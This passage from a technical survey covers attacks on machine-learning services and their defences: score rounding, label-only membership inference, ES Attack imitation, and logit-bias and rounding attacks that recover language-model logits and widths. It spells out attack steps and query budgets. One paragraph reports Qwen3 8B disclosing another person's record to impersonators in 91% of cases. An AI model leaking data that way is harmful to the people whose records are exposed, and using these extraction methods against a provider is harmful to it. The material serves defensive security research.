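ENISA calls explainability a trade-off with security, because decisions that are easier to understand may also be easier to manipulate. It still recommends building explainable models, even if that means simplifying them, and lists a "lack of explainability and traceability of decisions taken" as a weakness that can lead to failures. It also cites a passage of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, under which people should be able to obtain an explanation of certain fully automated decisions.

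The conflict is sharpest where the law requires the most transparency. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules favour linear models because people can interpret them. Those are also the models that a single gradient or exact counterfactual can expose. A lender might reasonably decide that some of this information isn't worth keeping secret, since applicants have a strong interest in knowing how it judges them. The case for secrecy is stronger for a filter that protects people from spam or fraud.

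Visible reasoning helps people find faults. Otroshi Shahreza tested a rule that let registered representatives see another person's data. When someone claimed to be the representative while logged in as a different person, Qwen3 8B disclosed the record in 91% of cases. A developer could see from its reasoning that it had explained away the mismatch, and so know what to fix. The answer alone would show only that the check had failed. Customers who cannot read the reasoning lose this evidence, even though Anthropic and OpenAI charge them for the hidden tokens.

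As one compromise, ENISA suggests giving different users different amounts of detail. A lender could give each applicant one counterfactual about their own application, its developers full gradients, and an outside auditor access under a confidentiality agreement. Applicants could no longer submit whatever inputs they liked. The lender could also limit the counterfactual to one or two features and round it, for example from £1,873 of extra income to £2,000. The advice would still be valid, but an attacker could no longer calculate the boundary exactly from it.

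This arrangement works less well if users pool what they receive, as the attack on collected counterfactuals shows, or if one attacker opens many accounts. Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, but they also burden small developers and independent researchers, who may have good reasons to examine a model closely.

The operator also needs something more reliable than the model to enforce access levels. Some models in Otroshi Shahreza's tests compared identities well, disclosing data to at most 6% of impersonators, but Qwen3 8B's failures show that an operator can't assume this. As with passwords in a system prompt, leaving the data out is safer. If a hospital portal's software loads only the logged-in patient's record, the reasoning can't repeat another patient's details.

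## Returning only labels, fewer scores or rounded scores

An operator that must answer public queries can still return less in each answer, as ENISA recommends. There are five common ways to do this for a classifier. Suppose the animal model scores a photograph 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox.

| Limit | What the user receives | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Top score only | Cat 0.665 | Which animal came second, and how close it was |
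| Rounding to one decimal | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Small differences, especially between unlikely classes |
| Softmax temperature raised to 10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | The scores' meaning as probabilities |
| Altered scores | For example 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | Any assurance that the scores are the model's own |
| Label only | Cat | Every sign of how confident the model was |

The label is "cat" in every row. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "confidence masking" for defences that obscure the scores but have little or no effect on the label.

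### Rounding and exact recovery

Rounding is most effective against attacks that treat every score as exact. The two-feature logistic regression has weights of 2 and −2 and an offset of −1, and three queries were enough to recover all three numbers from its unrounded scores. The table shows the same queries with rounded scores.

| Input | Exact score | Two decimals | Logit from two decimals | One decimal | Logit from one decimal |
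|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | 0.27 | −0.995 | 0.3 | −0.847 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 0.73 | 0.995 | 0.7 | 0.847 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | 0.05 | −2.944 | 0.0 | none |

With scores rounded to two decimals, the attacker calculates weights of about 1.99 and −1.95, which is close enough for most purposes. With one decimal, the third score rounds to zero. Zero has no finite logarithm, so the third equation has no solution.

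Scores near 0 or 1 suffer most. For example, 0.0051 and 0.0149 both round to 0.01, although their logits are −5.27 and −4.19.

An attacker who notices this can choose better inputs. The input (1, 1) has an exact score of 0.2689, which rounds to 0.3. Using it instead of (0, 1) gives the copy weights of 1.69 and −1.69 and an offset of −0.85. All three are too small by the same factor, so this copy returns the right label for every input. The equal scaling is a coincidence of these numbers, but the example shows that a copy with the wrong parameters can still make the right decisions.

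More queries recover the scale too. If the second feature stays at 0 and the first rises, the rounded score changes from 0.3 to 0.4 where the true score is 0.35. By repeatedly halving the interval, the attacker locates this change at a first-feature value of 0.1905. The change from 0.4 to 0.5, where the true score is 0.45, is at 0.3997. These two points give the attacker two equations with accurate scores, which yield a first weight of 2.00 and an offset of −1.00. Each search takes about 13 queries, so finding the second weight with a third search would bring the total to about 39 queries, instead of the three needed with unrounded scores.

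This works only if the attacker can make very small changes to the input, so it fails if the features are categories or whole numbers. Recovering a neural network exactly is also much harder, because scores rounded to two decimals are far coarser than the 16-bit arithmetic that already made most of Abad and colleagues' measurements fail.

Rounding should make model inversion harder for a similar reason. If the same logistic model is used to recognise two-pixel images, brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 0.2689 to 0.2729. Both round to 0.27, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped. One pixel among thousands would usually have an even smaller effect. The attacker would have to make larger changes or alter many pixels at once.

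### Rounding and imitation

Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, tested rounding against an attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the original. This attacker has no training data and no similar images. The attack repeats a cycle:

1. Send the service a batch of images, which at first are random noise.
2. Train a substitute model to reproduce the scores the service returns.
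3. Choose random lists of scores, and adjust new noise images until the substitute gives each image its chosen scores.
4. Send the new images to the service and continue.

People can't recognize anything in the images, but the substitute learns from them. The table shows how accurately the original models and the copies classified real test images.

| Images | Original | Copy from full scores | Copy from two decimals | Copy from top score only |
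|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 91.9% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Japanese characters | 95.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding to two decimals made almost no difference, except on handwritten digits, where the copy improved. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty sometimes helps training, though variation between runs could also explain the improvement. On the digits and the Japanese characters, rounding to one decimal weakened the attack. With no decimals, so that every score was 0 or 1, the copies were still more than 80% accurate.

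Imitation still works with rounded scores because the copy is fitted to millions of answers, and rounding raises some scores and lowers others, so the errors tend to cancel out. The copy also only has to rank the right class first, not match its score. Equation solving uses only as many answers as there are unknowns, so every rounding error causes errors in the recovered parameters.

Returning only the top score had a clearer effect on CIFAR-10, where the copy lost 11 percentage points. The attacker had to guess the hidden scores and split the remaining probability equally among them. If the service returns 0.70 for "truck", each of the other nine classes gets 0.033. This probably discards useful information, such as that a truck looks more like a car than like a frog.

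The number of queries is a bigger obstacle to this attack than rounding. Copying the digit model took about 120 million queries, or 2,000 for every image in its training set. At Amazon's prices this would cost $30,000, and the 750 million queries for CIFAR-10 would cost $187,500. Yuan and colleagues consider this cheap compared with hiring experts and collecting data. An operator could still make the attack impractical by limiting queries, but may have difficulty detecting it. When Yuan and colleagues ran PRADA, a published detector, on 300,000 images from the start of the digit attack, it flagged none of them.

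### Raising the temperature

A higher softmax temperature makes the scores look less informative, but at full precision it hides very little. An attacker who knows the temperature $T$ can reverse it by raising each score to the power $T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{q_i^{\,T}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,T}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the flattened score and $p_i$ is the original. An attacker who doesn't know the temperature $T$ can still copy the logistic model's decisions. When $T = 10$, equation solving gives weights of 0.2 and −0.2 and an offset of −0.1, which produce the same labels as the true weights and offset.

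Temperature matters more when the scores are also rounded. Rounded to two decimals, the flattened scores for cat and dog are 0.37 and 0.33. Undoing the temperature multiplies the rounding error by ten, so the estimated difference between the two logits is 1.14 instead of 1. Without the higher temperature, the estimate from rounded scores was 1.03.

Flattening can also help the attacker, because it moves small scores away from zero. The logistic model's score for (0, 1) rounds to 0.0 at one decimal. At a temperature of 10 it becomes 0.4256, which rounds to 0.4 and gives the attacker a usable, if inaccurate, equation. Flattening mostly harms honest users, who can no longer tell from a score of 0.367 for "cat" that the model's original score for "cat" was about twice the total for all the alternatives.

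### Copying a model from labels

With labels alone, the attacker can find where the answer changes but not how confident the model is on either side. For the logistic model, the attacker varies the first feature with the second fixed at 0 and finds a change from "no" to "yes" at (0.5, 0). Repeating the search with the second feature fixed at 0.5 gives another change at (1, 0.5). The model's boundary is the line through these two points, so the attacker can predict every label.

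Tramèr and colleagues extended this kind of search to more complex models. For several types of model, their label-only copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of the input space, but building them took up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving. The network with 2,225 parameters, which took 11,125 queries with full scores, would need up to about 1.1 million. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the cost would rise from about $6 to as much as $556. That could deter someone who wants to avoid paying for a few thousand predictions, but it would do little to deter a competitor.

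### MemGuard

MemGuard (Jia et al., 2019) defends against membership attacks that pass the confidence vector to an attack model, as the attack by Shokri and colleagues does. It adds noise to the vector to mislead the attack model, but keeps the highest score in the same position so that the label never changes.

Suppose a model gives a training record scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. An attacker would take the 0.98 as a sign that the record was in the training data. A defended service might instead return 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, which could just as well be the scores of a record the model was not trained on.

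Choquette-Choo and colleagues built the strongest defense of this kind they could, allowing it to change the scores in any way that preserved the label. The usual confidence-based attack did no better than guessing against it. They also showed that an attacker can ignore the scores and get much of the same information from the labels.

### Membership inference from labels

The simplest label-only attack takes one query. If the model gives a record the wrong label, the attacker counts it as a non-member, and otherwise as a member. This is called the gap attack, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones:

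$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_\text{train} - \text{acc}_\text{test}}{2}$$

A model that is right about every training record and 66% of new ones gives the attacker an accuracy of 67%.

To do better, the attacker measures how much a record can change before its label does. This can stand in for the hidden confidence score, because a confident prediction takes more alteration to overturn. In a logistic regression, the link is exact. The distance from an input to the boundary is its logit, ignoring the sign, divided by a constant:

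$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

For the two-feature model the constant is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. The input (0, 0) has a logit of −1 and lies 0.35 from the boundary, while (0, 1) has a logit of −3 and lies 1.06 away, three times as far. Someone who measures these distances recovers the hidden confidence, apart from its scale.

The attacker can measure them by adding random noise to the inputs. If the attacker makes 1,000 copies of each input and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, about 760 copies of (0, 0) will keep the label "no", compared with about 983 copies of (0, 1). For records made up of yes-or-no features, the attacker flips some of the answers at random instead.

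Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this method and two others. One rotates or shifts an image slightly and checks whether the label stays the same, which can take as few as three queries. The other, the most precise of the three, starts from an image with a different label and moves along the decision boundary, looking for the point closest to the record. On CIFAR-10 it matched the confidence-based attack after about 2,500 queries per record, at a cost of about 25 cents.

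The next table shows the noise method's accuracy on four other data sets, with 10,000 queries per record. Half the tested records were members, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training data | Gap attack | Confidence attack | Confidence attack with MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
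| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard had no effect on the label-only attack, which uses only the predicted label, because MemGuard does not change that label. There is more reason to be cautious about the other figures. The models were trained on at most 10,000 records and overfitted badly, and on the census data the noise method did not improve on the gap attack. The attacker also knew the model's architecture and had similar data for setting the thresholds.

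#### The argument against masking

Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that masking defences looked effective because researchers had tested them against attackers who didn't adapt. Those attackers had learned from undefended models how to recognise members, and they kept using the same rule after the defence changed the scores.

The table's results for the shopping data contain a simple sign of this. A confidence vector includes the label, so anyone who receives one can carry out the gap attack, and a sensible attacker should never fall below 67.1%. A result of 50% means that the attack did not use information that was available. The paper recommends the gap attack as a check on any reported defence. It also considers rounding and shorter score lists, proposed by Shokri and colleagues among others, unlikely to resist label-only attacks.

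Confidence-based tests can mislead developers about training methods as well. One defence, adversarial regularisation, trains the classifier to fool a membership attack. It brought the confidence attack to within 3 points of guessing, but the label-only attacks still did significantly better. In another experiment, training on shifted copies of the images raised a CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the confidence attack. But it strengthened the label-only attack that used shifted images, because the model had learned those images too.

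### Fewer queries and fewer false alarms

Defenders of masking reasonably replied that thousands of queries about one person are expensive and easy to notice. Early label-only attacks also found very few members at the low false-positive rates that papers such as *LeakBoost* (2026) now treat as the main test.

Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, answered both points with an attack that sends the target one query per record:

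1. Train several surrogate models on data similar to the target's training set.
2. Use some of the surrogates to work out which small changes to the record would make a model misclassify it.
3. Increase the changes until the other surrogates, which act as a check, lose confidence in the correct label.
4. Send the altered record to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, count the record as a member.

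The surrogates were not trained on the record, so the alteration should be just large enough to make such a model misclassify it. Earlier attacks used one threshold for every record, so records that were easy to classify passed it whether or not they were members. Of the 4.4% of CIFAR-10 records that the boundary method rated most likely to be members, 39% were non-members, compared with 10% for OSLO.

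The table gives the share of members found on CIFAR-100.

| False-positive rate | Best earlier label-only attack | OSLO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 18.9% |

Limiting queries does little against this attack because most of the work happens on the attacker's own computers. MemGuard did not stop it either. The attack still worked on CIFAR-10 when the surrogates and the target used different training algorithms. However, the attacker needs suitable data. In the CIFAR tests, the attacker had 25,000 images from the same source as the training set. Someone without comparable hospital records, for example, would find it much harder to attack a hospital's model.

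Hiding the scores may still have some value. On CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA, which uses scores, identified about four times as large a share of the training members as OSLO, which uses only labels. However, the two experiments attacked different models.

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has extended label-only attacks to language models, where the attacker sees text but no token probabilities, with weaker results. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier label-only methods mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing, while methods that used probabilities reached 0.83. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes newer methods that estimate the missing probabilities from how close the model's words are in meaning to the original text. OSLO's result for image classifiers still stands,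 but these findings suggest that withholding scores protects some kinds of model better than others.

#### Randomising the label

An operator can also change how the label is chosen. *LDL* (Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence that doesn't require retraining the model. It makes several noisy copies of each input, averages the model's scores for them and returns the label with the highest average. Small alterations to the input are then less likely to change the label, so members and non-members of the training data need similar amounts of alteration before their labels change.

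Rajabi and colleagues report that this reduced the success of label-only attacks on all seven data sets they tried. More noise gives more protection, but the smoothed model may return a different label from the original, possibly a wrong one. The protection also depends on the boundary's shape, and the two-feature model would get none, because symmetrical noise leaves a straight boundary where it was. The defence predates OSLO and was designed against attackers who estimate a record's distance from the boundary.

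### Guidance from OWASP and MITRE

Current OWASP guidance still recommends masking confidence scores, a control it calls "obscure confidence". It suggests rounding scores, replacing them with coarse ranges or removing them, and says this makes model inversion, membership inference and copying "harder, slower, and less reliable". It also warns that attackers can estimate confidence by making small changes to an input, and that masking does not fully prevent label-only membership inference. It advises operators to test the benefit in their own system.

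The evidence supports the warnings more than it supports the general claim. In the ES Attack experiments, rounding scores to two decimals did not make imitation noticeably less reliable.

The current version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has an entry called "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation", revised in July 2026. It advises operators to return only what the application requires, and to consider withholding or coarsening scores, rankings, labels and other details. The stated aim is to make it harder to discover, extract or replicate a model and to search for adversarial examples.

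The evidence supports this modest aim for exact extraction, but less firmly for adversarial examples, because an attacker can make those on a copy of the model. When Yuan and colleagues altered images using copies made from full scores, more than 90% of the images also fooled the original models.

Both organisations also recommend limiting queries. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about seven days at one query a minute, which gives the operator time to notice. That would seriously hinder the noise method, which used 10,000 queries for each record. MITRE cautions that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests, and OSLO is such an attack.

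### Uses that need accurate scores

Some users can't do their work with only a label. In medical triage, a model might estimate that one patient has a 34% chance of a heart attack and another a 4% chance. Both would get the label "no", but the first needs attention much sooner. The scores must also be calibrated, meaning that about 34 of every 100 patients given a 34% chance do have a heart attack. Banks that price loans by the risk of default need calibrated scores too. Fraud investigators deciding which cases to open first need only a reliable ranking.

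Calibrated scores also let users choose their own threshold. If missing a heart attack is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, staff should act whenever the probability exceeds 0.1, not 0.5. Rounding to one decimal would prevent staff from telling which side of that threshold many patients are on, because 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1. A higher temperature would move every score towards the middle, and MemGuard could return a misleading number as long as the label stayed the same.

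OWASP makes an exception for systems that need to return confidence scores, such as medical decision support, but still advises operators to reveal as little as possible by rounding the scores or adding noise. Coarse ranges are safer for patients than noise if their boundaries match the thresholds at which staff act. A hospital that treats patients who score above 0.1 could show "below 0.1", "0.1 to 0.5" and "above 0.5" without changing who gets treated.

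OWASP also lists medical triage among the uses where rate limits may be unsuitable, because they could block urgent requests. A triage service may therefore be unable to rely on either masking or rate limits. It can still restrict access to identified staff, who have less reason than anonymous customers to attack the model and whose queries the hospital can trace.

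## Withdrawing token probabilities and logit bias from language-model interfaces

A language-model provider can return less information by leaving logprobs out of its output. It must also decide whether to offer logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used the two features together to recover the widths of five OpenAI models and the last layers of two, and they also proposed defences against this attack.

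| Defence | Effect on the attack | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks it | Customers lose a way to steer text |
| Replace logit bias with a block-list | Blocks it | Customers can ban tokens but not promote them |
| Forbid bias and logprobs in the same query | Makes it about ten times as expensive | A patient attacker can still succeed |
| Add noise to the logits | Blocks it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
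| Limit biased queries for each prompt | Stops the attacker collecting enough logits | The provider must track queries across accounts |
| Detect suspicious queries | Stops attackers it recognises | Attackers have often evaded such detectors |
| Disguise the width | Makes the model look wider than it is | Repeated queries may expose the disguise |

A block-list needs a size limit if customers can also see logprobs. A customer can ban the most likely tokens to see the logprobs of the next most likely ones. With five logprobs per answer and a limit of 300 banned tokens, they could learn the logprobs of about 305 tokens for each prompt, far too few to measure a model width of 4,096.

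Adding noise to the outputs leaves a similar gap. If the provider draws new noise for every answer, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. The attack then takes 100 times as many queries but still works.

The limit on biased queries relies on the attacker needing at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width. At five logits per query, 819 queries would yield 4,095, one too few for a width of 4,096. But a provider that chose 819 for this reason would reveal the width, so the limit must not depend on the true width. The provider would also have to pool all its customers' queries to catch someone using several accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

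The provider can disguise the width by adding extra columns to the last layer's matrix and feeding them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, look like a model of width 1,024. The extra columns are small enough to barely affect the predictions. But if the random numbers change with every query, two answers to the same prompt differ only in the directions the extra columns add. An attacker could use those differences to identify the added directions and subtract them from the measured width. Using the same random numbers each time a prompt is repeated would prevent this.

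A provider could also redesign the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two with a non-linear step between the parts, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the second part would need at least 10 billion parameters. Finlayson and colleagues point to other designs that avoid the low-dimensional output space. Those designs require training a new model, which makes them the most expensive defence.

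Carlini and colleagues say only that the changes OpenAI and Google made in response to the attack resemble these proposals. OpenAI had already restricted a similar combination in 2023, when it stopped customers from getting logprobs for the text of their prompts. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI's response to the 2024 attack relied on the attack being inefficient without logprobs.

### Attacks on restricted interfaces

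An interface that returns only the most likely token's logprob and allows only one bias value, −1, still leaks information about other tokens. Carlini and colleagues considered these restrictions stricter than any a provider would adopt.

A bias of −1 divides a token's exponential by $e$, or about 2.718. The softmax denominator shrinks, so every other token's probability rises slightly. If the biased token originally had probability $p$, the top token's logprob rises by

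$$\Delta = -\ln\left(1 - p\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)\right)$$

For a token with a probability of 0.1, the rise is 0.065. The attacker sends the prompt once without a bias and once with it, measures the rise, and solves for $p$:

$$p = \frac{1-e^{-\Delta}}{1-1/e}$$

Carlini and colleagues describe the result of this formula as a logprob, but it is a probability.

The method works poorly for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion would raise the top logprob by about 0.0000000006. Near −0.4, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000003 apart, so rounding would erase the change. Most of a large vocabulary may be this unlikely in a given context.

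If the interface returns no logprobs, an attacker can still search for the smallest bias that makes each token appear, as in the attack on hidden prompts. In the toy model with logits (1, 2, 3, −1), the fourth token's logit is 4 below the third's. Biases of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 all make the fourth token appear, but 3.125 does not, so the gap is between 3.125 and 6.25. Each query halves the range, so ten queries narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1.

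A faster version biases many tokens at once and observes which one wins. The table compares the methods that Carlini and colleagues measured.

| What the interface returns | Method | Precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Compare four tokens with a reference | 23.0 bits | 0.25 |
| Top logprob | Apply a bias of −1 | 6.1 bits | 1.0 |
| Selected token | Search for one token at a time | 7.2 bits | 10.0 |
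| Selected token | Search for many tokens at once | 18.0 bits | 3.7 |

The last method gains nearly five bits per query, more than the one bit a yes-or-no answer could supply, because each answer picks out one token from many. The method is also more precise than the one that uses the top logprob, so hiding that last logprob would not by itself make the logits safer.

Hiding logprobs makes these attacks more expensive. If the attack costs ten times as much without them, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the whole output space of a similar model would cost $16,384 without logprobs, compared with $512 with them. The $16,384 estimate assumes eight queries per token, but a simple binary search would need 27 to reach the precision they specify. A company could afford any of these amounts, and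 if an attacker published the map, others would avoid most of the expense.

Removing logit bias is more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as temperature and top-k, might also leak logits if customers could set them freely. Later work estimated models' widths through more restricted interfaces, but required far more text and gave only rough results.

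### What rounding reveals

Chen and Gong's rounding attack, published in October 2026, recovers the constant that all the logits share, even if the interface returns only the selected token.

Their example has two tokens, called the anchor and the target. The logits are 30 and 28 in one case and 29.875 and 27.875 in the other. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The attacker adds 2 to the anchor's logit and about 4.0000014 to the target's. In exact arithmetic, the target's logit would then be higher by about 0.0000014 in both cases.

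The gap between adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. It is about 0.0000038 just above 32 and half that just below. In the first case, the anchor's sum is exactly 32 and the target's slightly larger sum rounds to the same value, so the two tie. In the second case, both sums are near 31.875, where the gap is small enough for the target to stay ahead. If the software breaks ties in the anchor's favour, the selected token reveals which pair of logits the model produced.

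To recover an unknown pair of positive logits, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Use two queries to choose the tokens: the normal winner, then the token that wins when a negative bias suppresses it.
2. Search for the gap between their logits, which takes up to 23 queries.
3. Find out which token wins ties, which takes three.
4. Push both sums towards a power of two. Above it, the winners follow a pattern that repeats every four grid steps, and up to three queries locate the anchor within that pattern.
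5. Search the remaining candidates for the anchor's exact value, which takes up to 21.

The total is at most 52 queries. The two logits determine the shared constant, so an attacker who has already recovered the differences between all the logits can calculate every logit exactly.

The 52-query limit assumes that the attacker already knows a suitable range for the logits. Chen and Gong tested the attack on their own servers running vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for serving language models. With one preset range, it recovered 301 of 384 pairs and returned wrong values for the other 83. A version that tried two ranges, checked its answers and switched tokens when necessary recovered all 384 pairs from a small Qwen model. It needed 118.5 queries on average and at most 312.

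The attack also requires the software to choose the top token every time, settle ties consistently, and add each bias in a single 32-bit step. Most importantly, the logits must be identical across queries. Servers often process several customers' requests together, and the batch size can slightly change the logits. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size from one to four, the recovered values changed for 15 of 16 prompts, though each answer was correct for its own batch size. A customer of a commercial service can't control the batch, so success on the tested servers doesn't show that the attack would work on OpenAI's or Google's.

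Repeating queries can compensate for some wrong answers when the logits stay fixed, but it can't identify one exact value if the logits keep changing. In a simulation with fixed logits and 10% of answers wrong, a method that repeated uncertain comparisons recovered 2,502 of 2,520 cases, using about 243 answers per case.

The constant is useful mainly for completing a copy of the last layer, because differences between logits leave out a component that every token's row shares. Chen and Gong recovered this component for a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64, using at least 1.37 million token selections. The coordinates of the earlier layers remained unknown, as in the attacks that use logprobs.

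The fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example become 0 and −2, so no later query can distinguish them. Subtracting after adding the bias does not help, because the rounding has already happened. In 38,968 comparisons between sets of logits that differed only by a constant, the original software selected different tokens 2,578 times. Subtracting afterwards left all of these differences in place, while subtracting first removed them.

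This change has little effect on ordinary use. It altered none of the choices under 9,216 random biases. Under 3,168 biases set very close to the tipping point, it altered 369 choices, all of which had been ties. Some penalties for repeated words depend on the logits' absolute size, so developers need to check where in the sequence they subtract. The fix protects only the constant, so attackers can still recover the differences between logits.

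### Which interfaces still return logprobs

Some researchers wrote in 2026 that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic returns logprobs. *Echoes within the Reasoning*, a survey by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), lists documented limits that seem to conflict with this claim.

| Interface | Maximum logprobs per position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 |
| Google Gemini | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 20 |
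| Kimi and GLM, through Cloudflare | 20 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 5 |

Both can be right, because an interface can offer an option that its newest models don't support. Lu and colleagues say they aren't claiming that every model supports logprobs, and they warn that some of DeepSeek's reasoning models may restrict them. Their survey doesn't include Anthropic. They also have a reason to stress how common logprobs are, because a model's owner needs them to check the watermark the paper proposes.

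OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for options can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and describes it as expected across the GPT-5 series. A forum post is weaker evidence than documentation, but the quoted message is specific.

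Log probabilities (logprobs) were more widely available for older models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that, in 2025 tests of OpenRouter, logprobs were available from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and every available xAI model. xAI returned eight per position, while Azure and Fireworks returned five. Many open-weight models also provided logprobs, and anyone who runs such a model on their own server can turn them on.

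The evidence suggests that OpenAI has withdrawn logprobs from at least some of its reasoning models while keeping the option in its interface. It doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 returns them. Developers who depend on logprobs have to check each model they use, and perhaps each reseller.

Logit bias also remains a documented option. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, cite documentation for it from OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks. As with logprobs, a documented option may not work on every model.

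### What customers lose

Customers use logprobs to judge how much to trust an answer. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer emails, and the model labels two of them "refund", one with a probability of 0.97 and the other with 0.52. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the company could handle the first automatically and send the second to an employee. Without logprobs, it could estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but if the true probability were 0.9, 100 repetitions would still leave a standard error of 3 percentage points.

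Logit bias lets customers adapt a model they can't retrain. Cohen and colleagues collected a model's answers to practice problems, along with the probabilities of the tokens it chose, and calculated which tokens tended to lead to correct answers. They then added one fixed list of biases at every step, which raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. A similar method for shortening answers cut their average length from 941 to 864 tokens.

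These gains are modest, and retraining shortened the answers much more. Cohen and colleagues also used an open model and a list of biases covering its whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. About 1,700 of those biases were notably large, whereas OpenAI's interface accepted only 300 biases when Carlini and colleagues attacked it.

This method would still work if the interface forbade logprobs and logit bias in the same query, because it needs probabilities only while it learns the biases, not when it applies them. Replacing logit bias with a block-list would prevent it, because the method has to promote tokens as well as suppress them.

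### Checking for silent changes

Logprobs also let outsiders check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Such a change can matter to a company that tested its software with one version, or to a researcher who needs the same version to repeat an experiment. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. It does this several times in each of two periods and compares the averages.

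The method compares averages because logprobs vary slightly even when the model stays the same. It tests whether a difference is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers from both periods into two random groups and counting how often these groups differ by at least as much as the real periods did.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. The table compares it with two methods that use only text.

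| Method | AUC for detecting a change | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The logprob method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though all three methods had difficulty with LoRA fine-tuning, which makes much smaller changes.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the published weights to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so the 37 cases justify further questions but don't prove that anyone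 swapped a model.

Providers can also obstruct this kind of monitoring, for example by recognising the test prompt and returning stored logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter. At the prices in the table, that would raise the annual cost of hourly checks to only about $1.70. Withdrawing logprobs altogether is a much bigger obstacle because it leaves auditors with the text-only methods.

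### Accountability and secrecy

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should consider keeping the features that leak a model's output space, because customers who can check a model for themselves have more reason to trust its provider. They consider the harm small because a model's width is of little use to a competitor, and attackers could already imitate models or reconstruct prompts, though less efficiently.

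The argument is strong for the model's width but weaker for hidden prompts, which the same leak makes easier to recover. An operator with confidential instructions in a system prompt may reasonably care more about that risk than about outside audits.

Carlini and colleagues quote the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI withheld technical details because of "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Training a model is expensive, and knowing more about it can make it easier to attack. The competitive argument applies more clearly to complete lists of probabilities, which help rivals train imitations, than to the model's width alone. But rivals can also train on text, and Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs add much to the threat of imitation.

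A provider could block the attack on the last layer and still let customers track changes to the model, because tracking takes a few logprobs for one token and no logit bias. The more detailed audits that Finlayson and colleagues propose need complete outputs, which customers can't obtain without logit bias. A provider could offer those outputs to selected auditors under contract, but customers would then have to rely on the auditors instead of checking for themselves.

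## Limiting what the model learns with differential privacy

Withholding scores or logprobs changes only what users receive, so a label-only attack or a well-chosen prompt may still expose a patient's record that the model has memorised. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the model during training.

### The definition

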